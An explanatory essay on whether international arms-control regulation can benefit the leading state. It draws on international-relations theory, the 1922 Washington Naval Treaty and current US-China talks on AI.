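# Whether International Regulation Can Benefit the Leading State

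## What it means for a leading state to gain from regulation

International regulation of a technology is a set of rules, agreed among states, about who may build it, how much of it, and for what use. Governments have negotiated such rules for warships, nuclear weapons, missiles and germ weapons, often when one state was well ahead of the others. The state that would have built the most seems to give up the most under a common limit, so the leader may expect any agreement to help its rivals catch up. Scholars of arms control have long asked whether that expectation is right, or whether an agreement can leave the leader better off than it would have been with none.

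Governments now face this question over artificial intelligence (AI). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of those of China, its closest competitor. In November 2026 Donald Trump told CBS that he did not mind guardrails but wanted no regulations that would leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, expects regulation, especially the kind that China proposes, to put the United States at a disproportionate disadvantage. The two governments have still begun to agree on small measures. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. In November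 they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which the US Treasury Secretary said had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft of a far larger agreement, under which both countries would stop all progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

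### Terms

The political scientist Stephen Krasner gave the standard definition of an international regime in *Structural causes and regime consequences*: the principles, norms, rules and procedures on which states' expectations converge in some area. Here the term has a narrower meaning, a set of international rules on a technology and any inspection and punishment that support them. The leading state is the one ahead in the technology when the rules are negotiated, even if it later falls behind.

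Arms control means agreed limits on weapons that the parties already have or could build. In 1961, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined it as cooperation between potential enemies, a definition the economist Gan (2026) uses in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Governments may have other motives besides cooperation. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims they have pursued, often in the same negotiation: disarmament, stability and advantage. In competitive arms control, a government seeks advantage by trying to limit its rival's strengths while leaving its own unrestricted.

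Non-proliferation means rules and pressure that keep a technology from states that do not yet have it. Its difference from arms control matters to a leading state, because under arms control the leader accepts limits along with its rival, while non-proliferation places most of the burden on other states. In both cases, verification is how the parties check that the others keep to the rules.

A state makes an absolute gain if it is better off than it would have been without the regime, whatever happens to others. It makes a relative gain if its position against its rivals is stronger than it would have been without the regime. That position can be measured as a gap (how many more weapons it has) or as a ratio (how many times as many). A state can gain in absolute terms and lose in relative terms, or the reverse, and theorists have long argued over which kind of gain governments ought to care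 about.

### The no-regime baseline

Both definitions compare the regime with the no-regime baseline, which is the course events would probably have taken without it. Comparing conditions under the regime with those just before it was signed would mix the regime's effect with everything else that happened over the same period, including changes in budgets, factories and laboratories.

A state's lead may shrink even without regulation, because rivals copy, and copying is often cheaper than inventing. In an illustrative scenario from Gan's model of two AI powers, the follower starts six months behind and draws 81 per cent of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. The figure does not measure any actual country. A leader that signs an agreement and then sees its lead narrow may blame the agreement for a loss that would have happened anyway. Without the agreement, it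 might even have lost the lead altogether. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that at most one side can win an open race to build AI at or beyond human level, and that nothing guarantees the winner would be the United States.

A freeze may also prevent a lead from growing. A state with new shipyards and a larger treasury than its rival gives up a lot by agreeing to a freeze, even though it changes nothing on the day of signing.

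Some critics of arms control hold that negotiations merely ratify the existing balance of forces. Where they are right, the agreed numbers are close to what each side would have built without an agreement, so the regime did not produce the balance. It may still have been worthwhile for other reasons, such as inspection.

Historians cannot observe a baseline, so they have to reconstruct it from building programmes, budget votes, intelligence estimates and what states did once the limits lapsed. The evidence is uneven. Few Soviet documents are available, for instance, so it is easier to establish which plans Washington gave up than which plans Moscow gave up. Moscow's plans matter more for deciding whether a treaty held the rival back.

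One remedy is to split the question into parts. *Disaggregating International Regimes*, Stokke's study of fisheries in the Barents Sea, separates what the parties know, what rules they adopt and how they behave, and also divides the question of what would have happened without the regime. The same approach helps with weapons, where one can be fairly sure that inspectors gave a government new information and still doubt that the rules changed how many missiles its rival built.

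### An example with ships

In a hypothetical case with two naval powers, the leader builds 20 ships and its rival builds 10 if there is no treaty. A treaty fixes the fleets at 15 and 9, and both sides comply.

The leader's ratio over its rival falls from 2.0 to 1.67, and the gap falls from 10 ships to 6, so the leader has lost relative strength by either measure. But it has also saved the price of five ships, while the rival has saved the price of one. If all ships cost the same, the leader has freed five times as much money as the rival, which it can spend on submarines (if the treaty doesn't limit them) or on anything else. Whether the treaty benefits the leader therefore depends on how one weighs savings against relative naval strength.

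The admiral might not attack the treaty, though. Suppose naval planners think three ships to the rival's two are enough to win. The old ratio of 2.0 and the new ratio of 1.67 both exceed 1.5, so the superiority the leader gave up added very little to its security, and it now has the same security with five fewer ships. If the planners need two to one, perhaps because part of the fleet must guard a second ocean, the treaty has taken away superiority that the leader needed.

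All this assumes that the leader would build 20 ships without the treaty, which is only a forecast. If its legislature would never have funded more than 15, the true baseline is 15 ships against the rival's 10, and the treaty reduces the rival's fleet by one ship without reducing the leader's.

| Situation | Leader | Rival | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of signing | 12 | 8 | 1.5 | 4 |
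| No treaty, legislature pays for 20 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 10 |
| No treaty, legislature pays for 15 | 15 | 10 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Treaty | 15 | 9 | 1.67 | 6 |

If the legislature would have funded only 15 ships without the treaty, the leader gains on both measures of relative strength, the gap and the ratio. It saves no money, because it would not have built the other five ships anyway. If the legislature would have funded 16, the gap is six ships with or without the treaty, and the ratio is slightly better with it. If the legislature would have funded 17 or more, the leader loses on both measures.

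The first row of the table adds an assumed starting point of 12 ships against 8. If the legislature would have paid for 20 ships without the treaty, the treaty did not strengthen the leader, even though the ratio rose from 1.5 to 1.67 and the gap widened from 4 to 6. Comparing only before and after would lead to the wrong conclusion in that case.

The Nixon administration faced this puzzle in 1969, when it proposed Safeguard, a missile defence system with 12 sites. Funding for the first phase passed the Senate only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a 50-50 tie. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy David Packard regarded missile defence as an American strength and had wanted all 12 sites. By the autumn, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, they had concluded that Congress would not pay for them in the near future, and they began to favour a strict treaty that would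 hold the Soviet Union to the two sites Congress had authorised. In the summer of 1970, the Senate debate suggested that more money might come after all. Laird and Packard now regretted the low limits that the United States had proposed that April and the Soviet Union had already accepted in principle. Their opinion of a strict limit reversed twice within about a year because they changed their estimate of the baseline, what Congress would fund without a treaty, and Soviet plans had little to do with it.

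### Benefits and costs

Numbers of weapons are only part of the account. A leader may benefit from a regime in five ways.

- It may save money. President Lyndon Johnson, who was paying for the Vietnam War and a large social programme at once, wanted an agreement with Moscow partly to avoid a costly race in missile defences. A saving counts only if the leader would really have spent the money.

- It may hold rivals below the level they would have reached. The limits can be equal on paper and still do this, if they cover something that the rival does better. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and permitted them underground. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, recounts how Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the treaty could increase American nuclear superiority, because the United States was more proficient at testing underground.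 McNamara wanted the senators' votes, so his claim is weak evidence that the treaty had this effect. It is better evidence of what a leader's government needed to be able to say.

- It may keep new rivals out. The test ban also made it much harder for a signatory without nuclear weapons to develop them. Cameron cites the historian Francis Gavin on why Washington cared: nuclear weapons have "power-equalizing effects", which help a weaker state to resist pressure from a stronger one. This benefit can be large even when the regime does nothing to the main rival, and in the 1960s the main rival wanted it too.

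- It may lower the risk of war or accident. The rival shares this benefit, so it appears in neither the ratio nor the gap, yet it may be worth more to the leader than all the rest. Weapons that reward the side that strikes first give both sides a reason to escalate quickly in a crisis, and a limit on such weapons weakens that reason. Accidents can call for something more modest. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the new channel to concentrate on events that do serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

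- It may tell the leader what its rivals are doing. Declarations and inspections replace guesses, and a government that has to guess tends to arm against the worst case. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. They expect governments to disagree about who is ahead, and warn that two sides could go to war with each believing its chances were good. Reliable knowledge would be worth a great deal in those conditions, and would be hard to get.

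The leader also gives up options of its own when it accepts a limit, and it loses the most when its lead is still growing. It loses the weapons it would have built, and it may also lose what its engineers would have learned from building and testing them, which a count of ships leaves out. Laird and Packard took this loss seriously. A total ban on missile defences would have made Soviet cheating far easier to detect, but they accepted a higher risk of cheating in return for a treaty that let the United States go on testing. Their allies in the administration also insisted on a clause that let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake.

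Cheating by other states can also reduce what a leading state gains from regulation. Germany and Japan both broke the naval limits they had accepted between the world wars. The damage depends largely on how long the other parties take to notice the cheating and then respond. The worst case is breakout, in which a state leaves or breaks an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before the others can act. Gan bases a theory of AI agreements on this delay and concludes that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance. By the same logic, a leading state that has kept its shipyards open can tolerate more uncertainty about its rival than one that has closed them.

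Inspection reduces that uncertainty, but it exposes secrets. An inspector who confirms the number of missiles at a base also learns where they are, which is useful to anyone who plans to destroy them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020, in work that Gan cites, that arms control is rare because the openness that would reassure a rival can endanger the state that grants it. Even when both sides get equal access, the leader usually has more worth stealing, so inspections can teach the follower more than they teach the leader. These losses are hard to quantify. Gan's model includes the resources used for monitoring but omits the security risk of transparency, so it probably makes an agreement look somewhat better for the leader than it would be.

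## Why theorists disagree about accepting limits on oneself

### The realist objection

Realism, a school of international relations theory, explains what states do by their power and their fear of one another. Kenneth Waltz, its most influential modern author, based his argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) on the absence of a world government. He wrote that an insecure state considering a bargain must ask "Who will gain more?", because a partner that gains more may later use the difference to damage or destroy the other. A leading state that follows this advice will reject a treaty that benefits it if the treaty benefits its rival more.

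Joseph Grieco put the idea into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

U = V − k(W − V)

Grieco expressed the value a government puts on a deal as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it minds the gap between them. If a treaty is worth 3 to the leader and 5 to its rival, U equals 3 − 2k, so the leader signs when k is below 1.5 and refuses when it is higher. Grieco expected k to be higher towards an old adversary than towards an ally, higher in security than in economic matters, and higher for a state in relative decline. A leader bargaining over weapons with its main rival should therefore have a high k, even while its own power is growing. But nobody can measure k in advance, so the formula is more useful for explaining a refusal than for predicting one.

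### How many rivals there are, and whether they can use force

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the objection is strong between two states but weakens as their number grows. Suppose the leader signs the same treaty in a world of five comparable states and compares itself with the average of the other four. Its rival gains 5 and the three outsiders gain nothing, so the other four gain an average of 1.25. The leader gains 3, which improves its position however much it cares about relative standing. With three states, the other two gain an average of 2.5, which is still less than the leader's 3. And if the leader stays out, two of the others may make a deal and gain on it.

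The averaging assumes that every other state matters equally to the leader. If the leader gives one rival more than 60 per cent of its concern, that rival's weighted gain exceeds 3 and the treaty again leaves the leader behind. Snidal accepted that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, so a leader with a single serious competitor can take little comfort from his reply.

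Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, asked why a government would care if its partner gained more. He assumed that states care only about what they themselves end up with, and that they could go to war. A partner's larger gain becomes dangerous if the partner can use it to win a war with losses small enough to make fighting worthwhile. If the losses would be too great, the same two states can cooperate on the same unequal terms. Waltz had treated concern about unequal gains as a general rule about states, but in Powell's model it depends on the losses from fighting.

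Powell's argument ought to reassure a leading state whose rival could not use a few more missiles without being destroyed in return. But in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer reports that while some scholars think even a small nuclear arsenal makes deterrence easy, others think slight advantages can decide how a crisis ends. A state can also use weapons to extract concessions without firing them. And if a technology let one side disarm the other without suffering much damage itself, force would become usable again, and Waltz's question about who gains more would matter again.

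### Bargaining over the terms

Governments can sometimes make a lopsided deal more even by changing its terms. If the rival conceded one unit of benefit to the leader, each side would gain 4, but the rival would rather keep its 5. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that nearly every attempt at cooperation begins with a dispute like this, because states must choose one of many possible agreements before they can enforce any of them.

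Earlier theorists, who concentrated on enforcement, reasoned that two states that expect to deal with each other for a long time can deter cheating by threatening to retaliate. Fearon agreed, but pointed out that governments may find it harder to agree on a regime the longer they expect it to last, because the terms matter more when each side has to live with them for decades. Each may then hold out and pay for an arms race while it waits for the other to give way.

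A leading state may put off accepting limits because it expects to get better terms later. In June 1955 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He argued that the greater military potential of the United States gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles knew that the arms race was costly, but he expected it to lead to better terms. He was wrong about numbers of weapons, since the Soviet Union was approaching parity by the early 1970s, according to *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018). Waiting is a bad bet for a leader whose lead is shrinking, because it depends on the leader's bargaining position improving.

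Fearon's evidence for the effect of a long future is only suggestive. Territorial disputes and civil wars, where a settlement is supposed to last, often produce long stalemates, while governments usually settle short-lived practical matters quickly. But other causes could produce the same pattern. Factions in a civil war, for instance, may refuse to settle because they do not trust one another to honour the agreement. Fearon also conceded that nobody has a good way to measure how much leaders value the future.

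### Whether the strong can write the rules

In talks among many states, a government that holds out for better terms risks exclusion. When negotiations with Britain over the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany threatened to create a free trade area of their own. Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) centres on this power to go ahead without others. Once some states have set up a new arrangement, the old situation is gone, and the remaining states can only join or stay out. A state may join even though it preferred the old situation, so its signature does not prove that the arrangement made it better off.

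Gruber's argument favours a leader that wants to write rules for states whose participation it doesn't need. For example, suppliers of a technology can agree among themselves to withhold it, and customers then have to deal with the group. The argument applies less well to limits on the leader's own weapons. If the main rival stays outside, the regime restrains the leader and its friends but not the rival, so the rival can usually block an agreement by refusing to sign.

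G. John Ikenberry gave a reason for a leader to restrain itself even when nobody can force it to. In *After Victory* (2001) he studied how the winners of major wars rebuilt international order, chiefly in 1815, 1919 and 1945. Weaker states fear that a dominant power will either bully them or abandon them. If the dominant power accepts rules that limit it, they have less reason to resist it and more reason to join its institutions. The rules may then outlast its superiority and preserve part of its position after it has declined. Ikenberry thought that democracies could make such promises more credibly, because outsiders can watch them reach decisions.

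This bargain is harder to strike with a rival that expects to catch up, because the rival can see that a freeze on weapons would preserve the leader's superiority. The Soviet Union rejected early American proposals for this reason, and Maurer calls them "simply too transparent". The leading states in Ikenberry's account bargained mostly with weaker states and allies, which had more to fear from being abandoned than an independent rival has. A leader may have to offer its rival something close to equality, or find a rival that believes its own prospects are getting worse.

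### What inspectors learn

Even when both governments like the terms, each needs to know whether the other is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control, because the monitoring needed to find out may reveal too much. They do not think a desire for superiority explains why agreements are rare, since even a government that wants to stay ahead should want to do so as cheaply as possible. They also do not think fear of cheating explains it, since a state can prove its compliance by allowing monitoring.

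Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. Under a deal, the watched state receives concessions in return for not arming. It keeps to the deal if cheating would cost it more than it could expect to gain. In simplified notation, and leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the condition is:

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − c

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat: the chance p that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, times the gain G from success, minus the cost c of trying. The left-hand side is the cheat's expected loss. The cheat forfeits S, the largest reward the deal can offer, if the effort succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons. It also forfeits S if the effort fails and the other side detects it, which happens with probability d.

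Suppose G is 100, c is 2 and S is 20. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success, the temptation is worth 8, and the watching state must be able to detect a failed effort at least a third of the time. If the state can arm more quickly, so that its chance of success is 20 per cent, the temptation rises to 18 and the required detection rate to about 88 per cent.

There is also an upper limit to the access a state can safely give inspectors. Inspectors who can detect more cheating also learn more about its bases, weaknesses and the condition of its armed forces. At some point the watching state would gain more by using that knowledge to attack or to build up its own forces than by keeping the deal. The watched state foresees this and refuses such access. Suppose it cannot safely allow a detection rate above 60 per cent. A deal is then possible with the slower cheat at any rate between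 33 and 60 per cent, but no rate works for the faster cheat, because deterring it requires 88 per cent. The deal must also be worth more to the watched state than expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

Sometimes spies and satellites can detect enough cheating without inspectors, so the trade-off does not arise. Coe and Vaynman explain the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 this way. When inspection is necessary, its danger depends on the weapon and where the state makes it. A ban on producing nuclear explosive material requires access to a few large plants. If states could produce the material freely and had only promised not to put it into weapons, inspectors might need to visit many military bases. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons also needs less monitoring than a ban on them, because a few hidden ones change the balance less. Civilian uses add another difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe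 point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that governments want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology.

The same reasoning suggests that an open society loses less from inspection than a closed one. The open society's press already reports much of what inspectors would see, and private firms with no military role may run the relevant plants. A leading democracy might therefore accept inspections that a secretive rival refuses. But openness is an advantage only if inspectors can work away from the democracy's most valuable technology.

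Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections never reassured the United States enough, and it invaded in 2003. Iraq also planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, so fear of espionage may not have been its only reason for obstructing inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev expressed a similar Soviet fear of espionage when he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that you cannot let a mouse into a room with a piece of cheese and expect it to leave the cheese alone.

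Coe and Vaynman see monitoring as the main problem, while Fearon puts more weight on the terms. The early Cold War supports Fearon on one point. Most American officials in the 1950s doubted that they could verify a treaty, but they also believed that an arms build-up would make the country safer even if they could. Satellites removed much of the monitoring problem in the early 1960s, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not sign a missile treaty until 1972. Good monitoring seems to have been necessary but not sufficient. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* likewise puts willingness to bargain before any question of enforcement. That willingness may depend on domestic events. Vaynman's new book argues that a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to an agreement, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

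### How equal limits can favour one side

Most of these theories treat arms control as a way to share the benefits of restraint, but Maurer argues that governments have also used it to compete. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, he traces each of arms control's three purposes to a different belief about why wars begin.

| Purpose | Supposed cause of war | What a treaty should do | A common criticism |
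|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Arms industries and other groups that promote war | Cut weapons and weaken those groups | States may lose the forces that deter attack |
| Stability | Weapons that reward whoever strikes first | Restrict those weapons and permit defensive ones | Many weapons serve both attack and defence |
| Advantage | Aggressive states | Keep such states weaker than peaceful ones | Treaties may not change the balance at all |

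People who seek stability tend to want permanent limits because they think certain weapons are dangerous in anyone's hands. Those who seek advantage treat a treaty as temporary and expect to drop it when circumstances change. Officials with opposite aims can therefore support the same treaty while expecting to benefit from it at different times.

A rival has less obvious reasons to sign a treaty that puts it at a disadvantage. Maurer suggests four ways it can happen. A government that wants stability may be tricked into signing. A leader in political trouble may accept poor military terms because a treaty is popular at home, which is how some observers interpret Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions. The two sides may gain different things, as the United States and Japan did in 1922. Or they may disagree about the future, so each expects the same limits to work in its favour.

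Limits that look equal can favour one side in three ways. They can slow a competition until one side is better prepared for it. They can ban weapons in one environment, such as missiles on land, which pushes the competition to the sea or the air, where one side is stronger. A cap on numbers also favours the side with better weapons. Suppose each side may have 1,000 missiles, and the leader's hit their targets 80 per cent of the time while the rival's hit 40 per cent. The leader can destroy 800 targets and the rival 400. Without the cap, the rival could match that by building 2,000 missiles. Maurer finds all three methods in the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow.

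Maurer later turned the idea into advice for the United States in *Arms Control Among Rivals* (2021). He argues that it should avoid limits where it has a decisive lead, seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate, and let rivals keep an advantage in weapons it does not want. He adds that limits on its strongest technologies may become more attractive as rivals catch up. By then, however, the United States would have less to offer in exchange for them.

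A rival can follow the same advice. If both governments protect their best weapons and try to restrict the other's, they will agree only where they value the weapons differently or make different forecasts. Competitive arms control therefore applies in fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suggest. Maurer's evidence is stronger on American motives than on results because so few Soviet documents are available.

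### Treaties that divide a rival's alliance

A treaty may help a leading state even if it changes no one's weapons. A major power can increase its relative power by splitting a rival's alliance, according to *Major Power Rivalry and Wedge Strategy of Concessions* (2026).

Crawford and Vu (2021), in *Arms Control as Wedge Strategy*, explain how arms negotiations can divide adversaries by changing how threatening they find other states, what they expect from formal commitments, and how much they trust one another.

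*Arms Control and Great-Power Politics* (Crawford and Vu, 2020) uses the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as an example of a treaty that widened an existing quarrel, in this case between the Soviet Union and China. The Kennedy administration knew that Moscow could not make China give up its nuclear programme, but it expected a Soviet-American test ban to set the two communist powers further against each other. Crawford and Vu recount that a CIA report that July called this a "by-product" of the talks. China refused to join, and Moscow publicly condemned the refusal. Since the two were already quarrelling, the treaty may have hastened a break that was coming anyway.

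When adversaries are drawing closer together, Crawford and Vu recommend conciliation, in which a state makes itself look less threatening to one of them to weaken their reason to unite. Crawford and Vu think Moscow tried this on Washington in the missile talks that ended in 1972, to keep the United States and China apart. Moscow gained some delay, but Washington and Beijing still normalised relations later in the decade. In that case the leading state was the target of the conciliation. A leading state that negotiates with an adversary can also unsettle its own allies.

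### Whether treaties only ratify a balance

Colin Gray's *House of Cards* (1992) gave the most sceptical version of the view that treaties merely ratify an existing balance. Gray argued that states can agree on meaningful limits only when they are unlikely to fight each other, in which case they do not need the limits. Robert Kaufman had made a related case about the naval treaties between the world wars. Fearon cites work by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom which found that Soviet-American agreements did not dramatically alter either side's arms policies.

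The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) restated Gray's case in August and added the complaint that the United States often keeps to the substance and spirit of an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. If so, the agreement has restrained the leader, and critics who object to that restraint cannot easily claim that the same limit is empty.

A treaty can also benefit the leading state without improving its relative position. *Arms Control and Arms Race* describes the aim in 1922 as stabilising the existing naval balance at lower levels. Such a treaty would save the leader money while preserving the ratio between the two forces.

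To find out whether a treaty changed the balance, historians can compare its limits with what each side had already ordered and funded. Cancelled orders and scrapped weapons suggest that the limits had an effect. Plans alone are weaker evidence, because governments sometimes start programmes to gain leverage in negotiations, a tactic Maurer recommends.

Cheating is also evidence that a treaty's limits are holding a rival back, since a state has little reason to break a limit it never wanted to exceed. A sudden shift of money into weapons the treaty doesn't cover is evidence of the same thing. If the rival quickly builds beyond the limits once they end, they were probably holding it back, unless a new war or a new government gave it a new reason to arm.

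## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that most admirals then regarded as the measure of sea power. Britain had the largest fleet, but the United States was building the most new ships. Either could count as the leading state, and the treaty affected them differently.

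### The building race

Congress had authorised the American programme of ten battleships and six battle cruisers in August 1916, to give the country a navy as strong as any other. By November 1921 the shipyards had finished one of these ships and were building the other 15. Japan's navy had considered the United States a possible enemy since 1907, and the Japanese government had approved an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers.

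Britain first tried to stop the naval race by example. Goldstein and Maurer (1994), in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, recount that it cancelled three large battle cruisers of the Hood class at the end of the First World War, hoping that the United States would slow down too. The United States did not, and in the winter of 1920–21 the British government reluctantly decided to build again. Prime Minister David Lloyd George said that entering a race with the United States would be the biggest decision since 1914, and conceivably bigger than the decision to go to war.

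### The offer and the treaty

President Warren Harding invited the naval powers to Washington, where his Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised them on the first day with a list of the ships each should give up. Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan abandon every capital ship they were building, scrap many older ones, and start no new ones for at least ten years. The Americans had already spent more than $330 million on their 15 unfinished ships. The Spectator (1921) reported in *The Washington Conference* that the plan would scrap 66 ships, including 30 American ships totaling 845,740 tons.

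The table compares Hughes's offer with the limits in the final treaty. The treaty's text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from Foreign Relations of the United States.

| Tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer: new ships to stop | 618,000 | 172,000 | 289,100 |
| Offer: older ships to scrap | 227,740 | 411,375 | 159,828 |
| Treaty: capital ships kept at first | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
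| Treaty: ceiling for capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Treaty: ceiling for aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |

The treaty set ceilings for capital ships in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with 175,000 tons each for France and Italy. Hughes had offered 500,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, and many histories, including Somogyi and Blanton's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2022), give those figures as the ceilings. The final ceilings were higher because Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a powerful battleship that it had hurried to finish before the conference could stop it. In exchange for the *Mutsu*, the Americans completed two battleships that were more than 90 per cent built, and the British were allowed to build two new ones (Naval Gazing, 2018).

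Apart from those ships and a few French and Italian replacements, no signatory could start building a capital ship until November 1931. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Smaller warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but each country could build as many as it liked.

Under Article XIX, the three main powers also promised not to build or strengthen bases on most of their Pacific islands. The promise covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, as well as Formosa and several island chains held by Japan. It did not cover Hawaii or Singapore.

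The treaty had no inspectors. Each government only had to tell the others the dates and dimensions of its replacement ships. The treaty would run until the end of 1936 and then stay in force until two years after any party gave notice to end it.

### Why Japan accepted 60 per cent

Japan's naval staff wanted a fleet 70 per cent as large as the American one. They planned to fight the American fleet after its Pacific crossing, and doubted that 60 per cent would be enough to win. Under the final ceilings, the difference between the two ratios was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

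During the talks, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, asked the navy's leaders in Tokyo what to do. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, quotes their reply, which called a 70 per cent ratio "absolutely mandatory" and a successful conference "absolutely imperative". They accepted a lower ratio because they expected a much more intense arms race if the talks collapsed, and thought Japan clearly could not match American numbers.

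British ministers had reasoned in the same way. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) quotes Austen Chamberlain, the finance minister, who had little doubt that the United States would outstrip Britain in a race. Harding had prepared for the other powers to refuse. A month before the conference, he told a friendly journalist off the record that in that case the United States would go into the race in earnest.

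In return, Kato obtained the promise on bases, a Japanese demand which meant that an American fleet sailing west would have no strong base beyond Hawaii. This allowed a fleet 60 per cent as large as its opponent's to do more. Kato told his colleagues that Japan, as much the weakest of the three powers, would benefit from tying the other two to a fixed ratio. Another admiral in his delegation, Kato Kanji, disagreed, and on the day Japan gave way he shouted in tears that war with America had begun.

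American negotiators knew a good deal about this argument because they were reading Japan's cables. Herbert Yardley's codebreaking office in New York, which the State Department and the Army jointly funded, had broken the Japanese diplomatic cipher. The U.S. Army credits Yardley's team with deciphering or translating nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, and says that knowing the lowest ratio Japan would accept gave the Americans a powerful position.

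Other accounts are more cautious. *The Black Chamber* (2021), a history by the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, rates the messages as of mixed importance because some arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already printed. It still concludes that they helped the negotiators bring Japan down to the minimum it would accept. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, found that messages reached Hughes between a day and two weeks after Tokyo or its delegates sent them, and that he barely changed the plan he had made beforehand. The cables probably made it safer for Hughes to hold out for 60 per cent. They cannot explain why Japan's leaders preferred 60 per cent to a naval race, and they can have gained the United States at most the 52,500 tons between the two ratios.

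### Whether there would have been a race

Bruce Berkowitz argued in *Calculated Risks* that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because none of the three countries would have paid for a race anyway. Much evidence supports his view. Senator William Borah was leading a campaign in Congress to cut naval spending, and his resolution pushed Harding into calling the conference. In 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to assume in their planning that there would be no great war for ten years. Kato said that Japan had no chance of building the eight-eight fleet and that he wanted an opportunity to scrap it.

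John H. Maurer (not the John D. Maurer who wrote *The Purposes of Arms Control*) replied to Berkowitz in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's book. He pointed out that two British attempts at an agreement had failed in 1919, and that hardly anyone in 1921 expected cuts as deep as those Hughes proposed. The American navy's senior board insisted on finishing the 1916 programme. Britain's naval chief, Admiral David Beatty, assumed it would be finished, and his government was resigned to building at least eight new capital ships in reply. An agreement that let all three navies grow was more likely than the one they signed.

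Maurer's evidence shows what officials expected, but most of them would not have voted on the money. Harding seems to have been unsure of Congress, since he told his advisers that the offer must be generous enough to put Congress behind the administration if a foreign power refused it. The programme's fate without a treaty could therefore have depended on why there was none. Congress might well have let the programme run down if nobody had called a conference, but it would have been more likely to fund it if Japan or Britain had publicly rejected a generous offer.

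The next table gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. For each case, it adds the unfinished ships that each country would have completed to the ships it first kept under the treaty. It leaves out older ships, the eight ships that Japan had planned but not begun, and any further British programme.

| Thousands of tons | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
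|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty ceilings | 525 | 525 | 315 | 60% |
| All three finish what they had begun | 1,119 | 752 | 557 | 50% |
| All three stop, except that the United States finishes two ships | 526 | 580 | 301 | 57% |
| Only the United States stops, after finishing two ships | 526 | 752 | 557 | 106% |

### What the United States gained and lost

If all three countries had finished their ships, the United States would have had twice Japan's tonnage and about one and a half times Britain's. The treaty instead gave it parity with Britain and a smaller lead over Japan, at five tons to three. The United States saved the cost of finishing and crewing the ships, but not the $330 million it had already spent.

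If Congress would have stopped the programme anyway, the treaty was an excellent bargain for the United States. It gave up ships that it was not going to finish, and in return Britain accepted equality and Japan stopped building. The size of the gain depends on what Japan would have done without the treaty. If Japan had also run out of money, the treaty ceilings were slightly worse for the United States than no treaty. If Japan had kept building alone, its fleet would have overtaken the American one.

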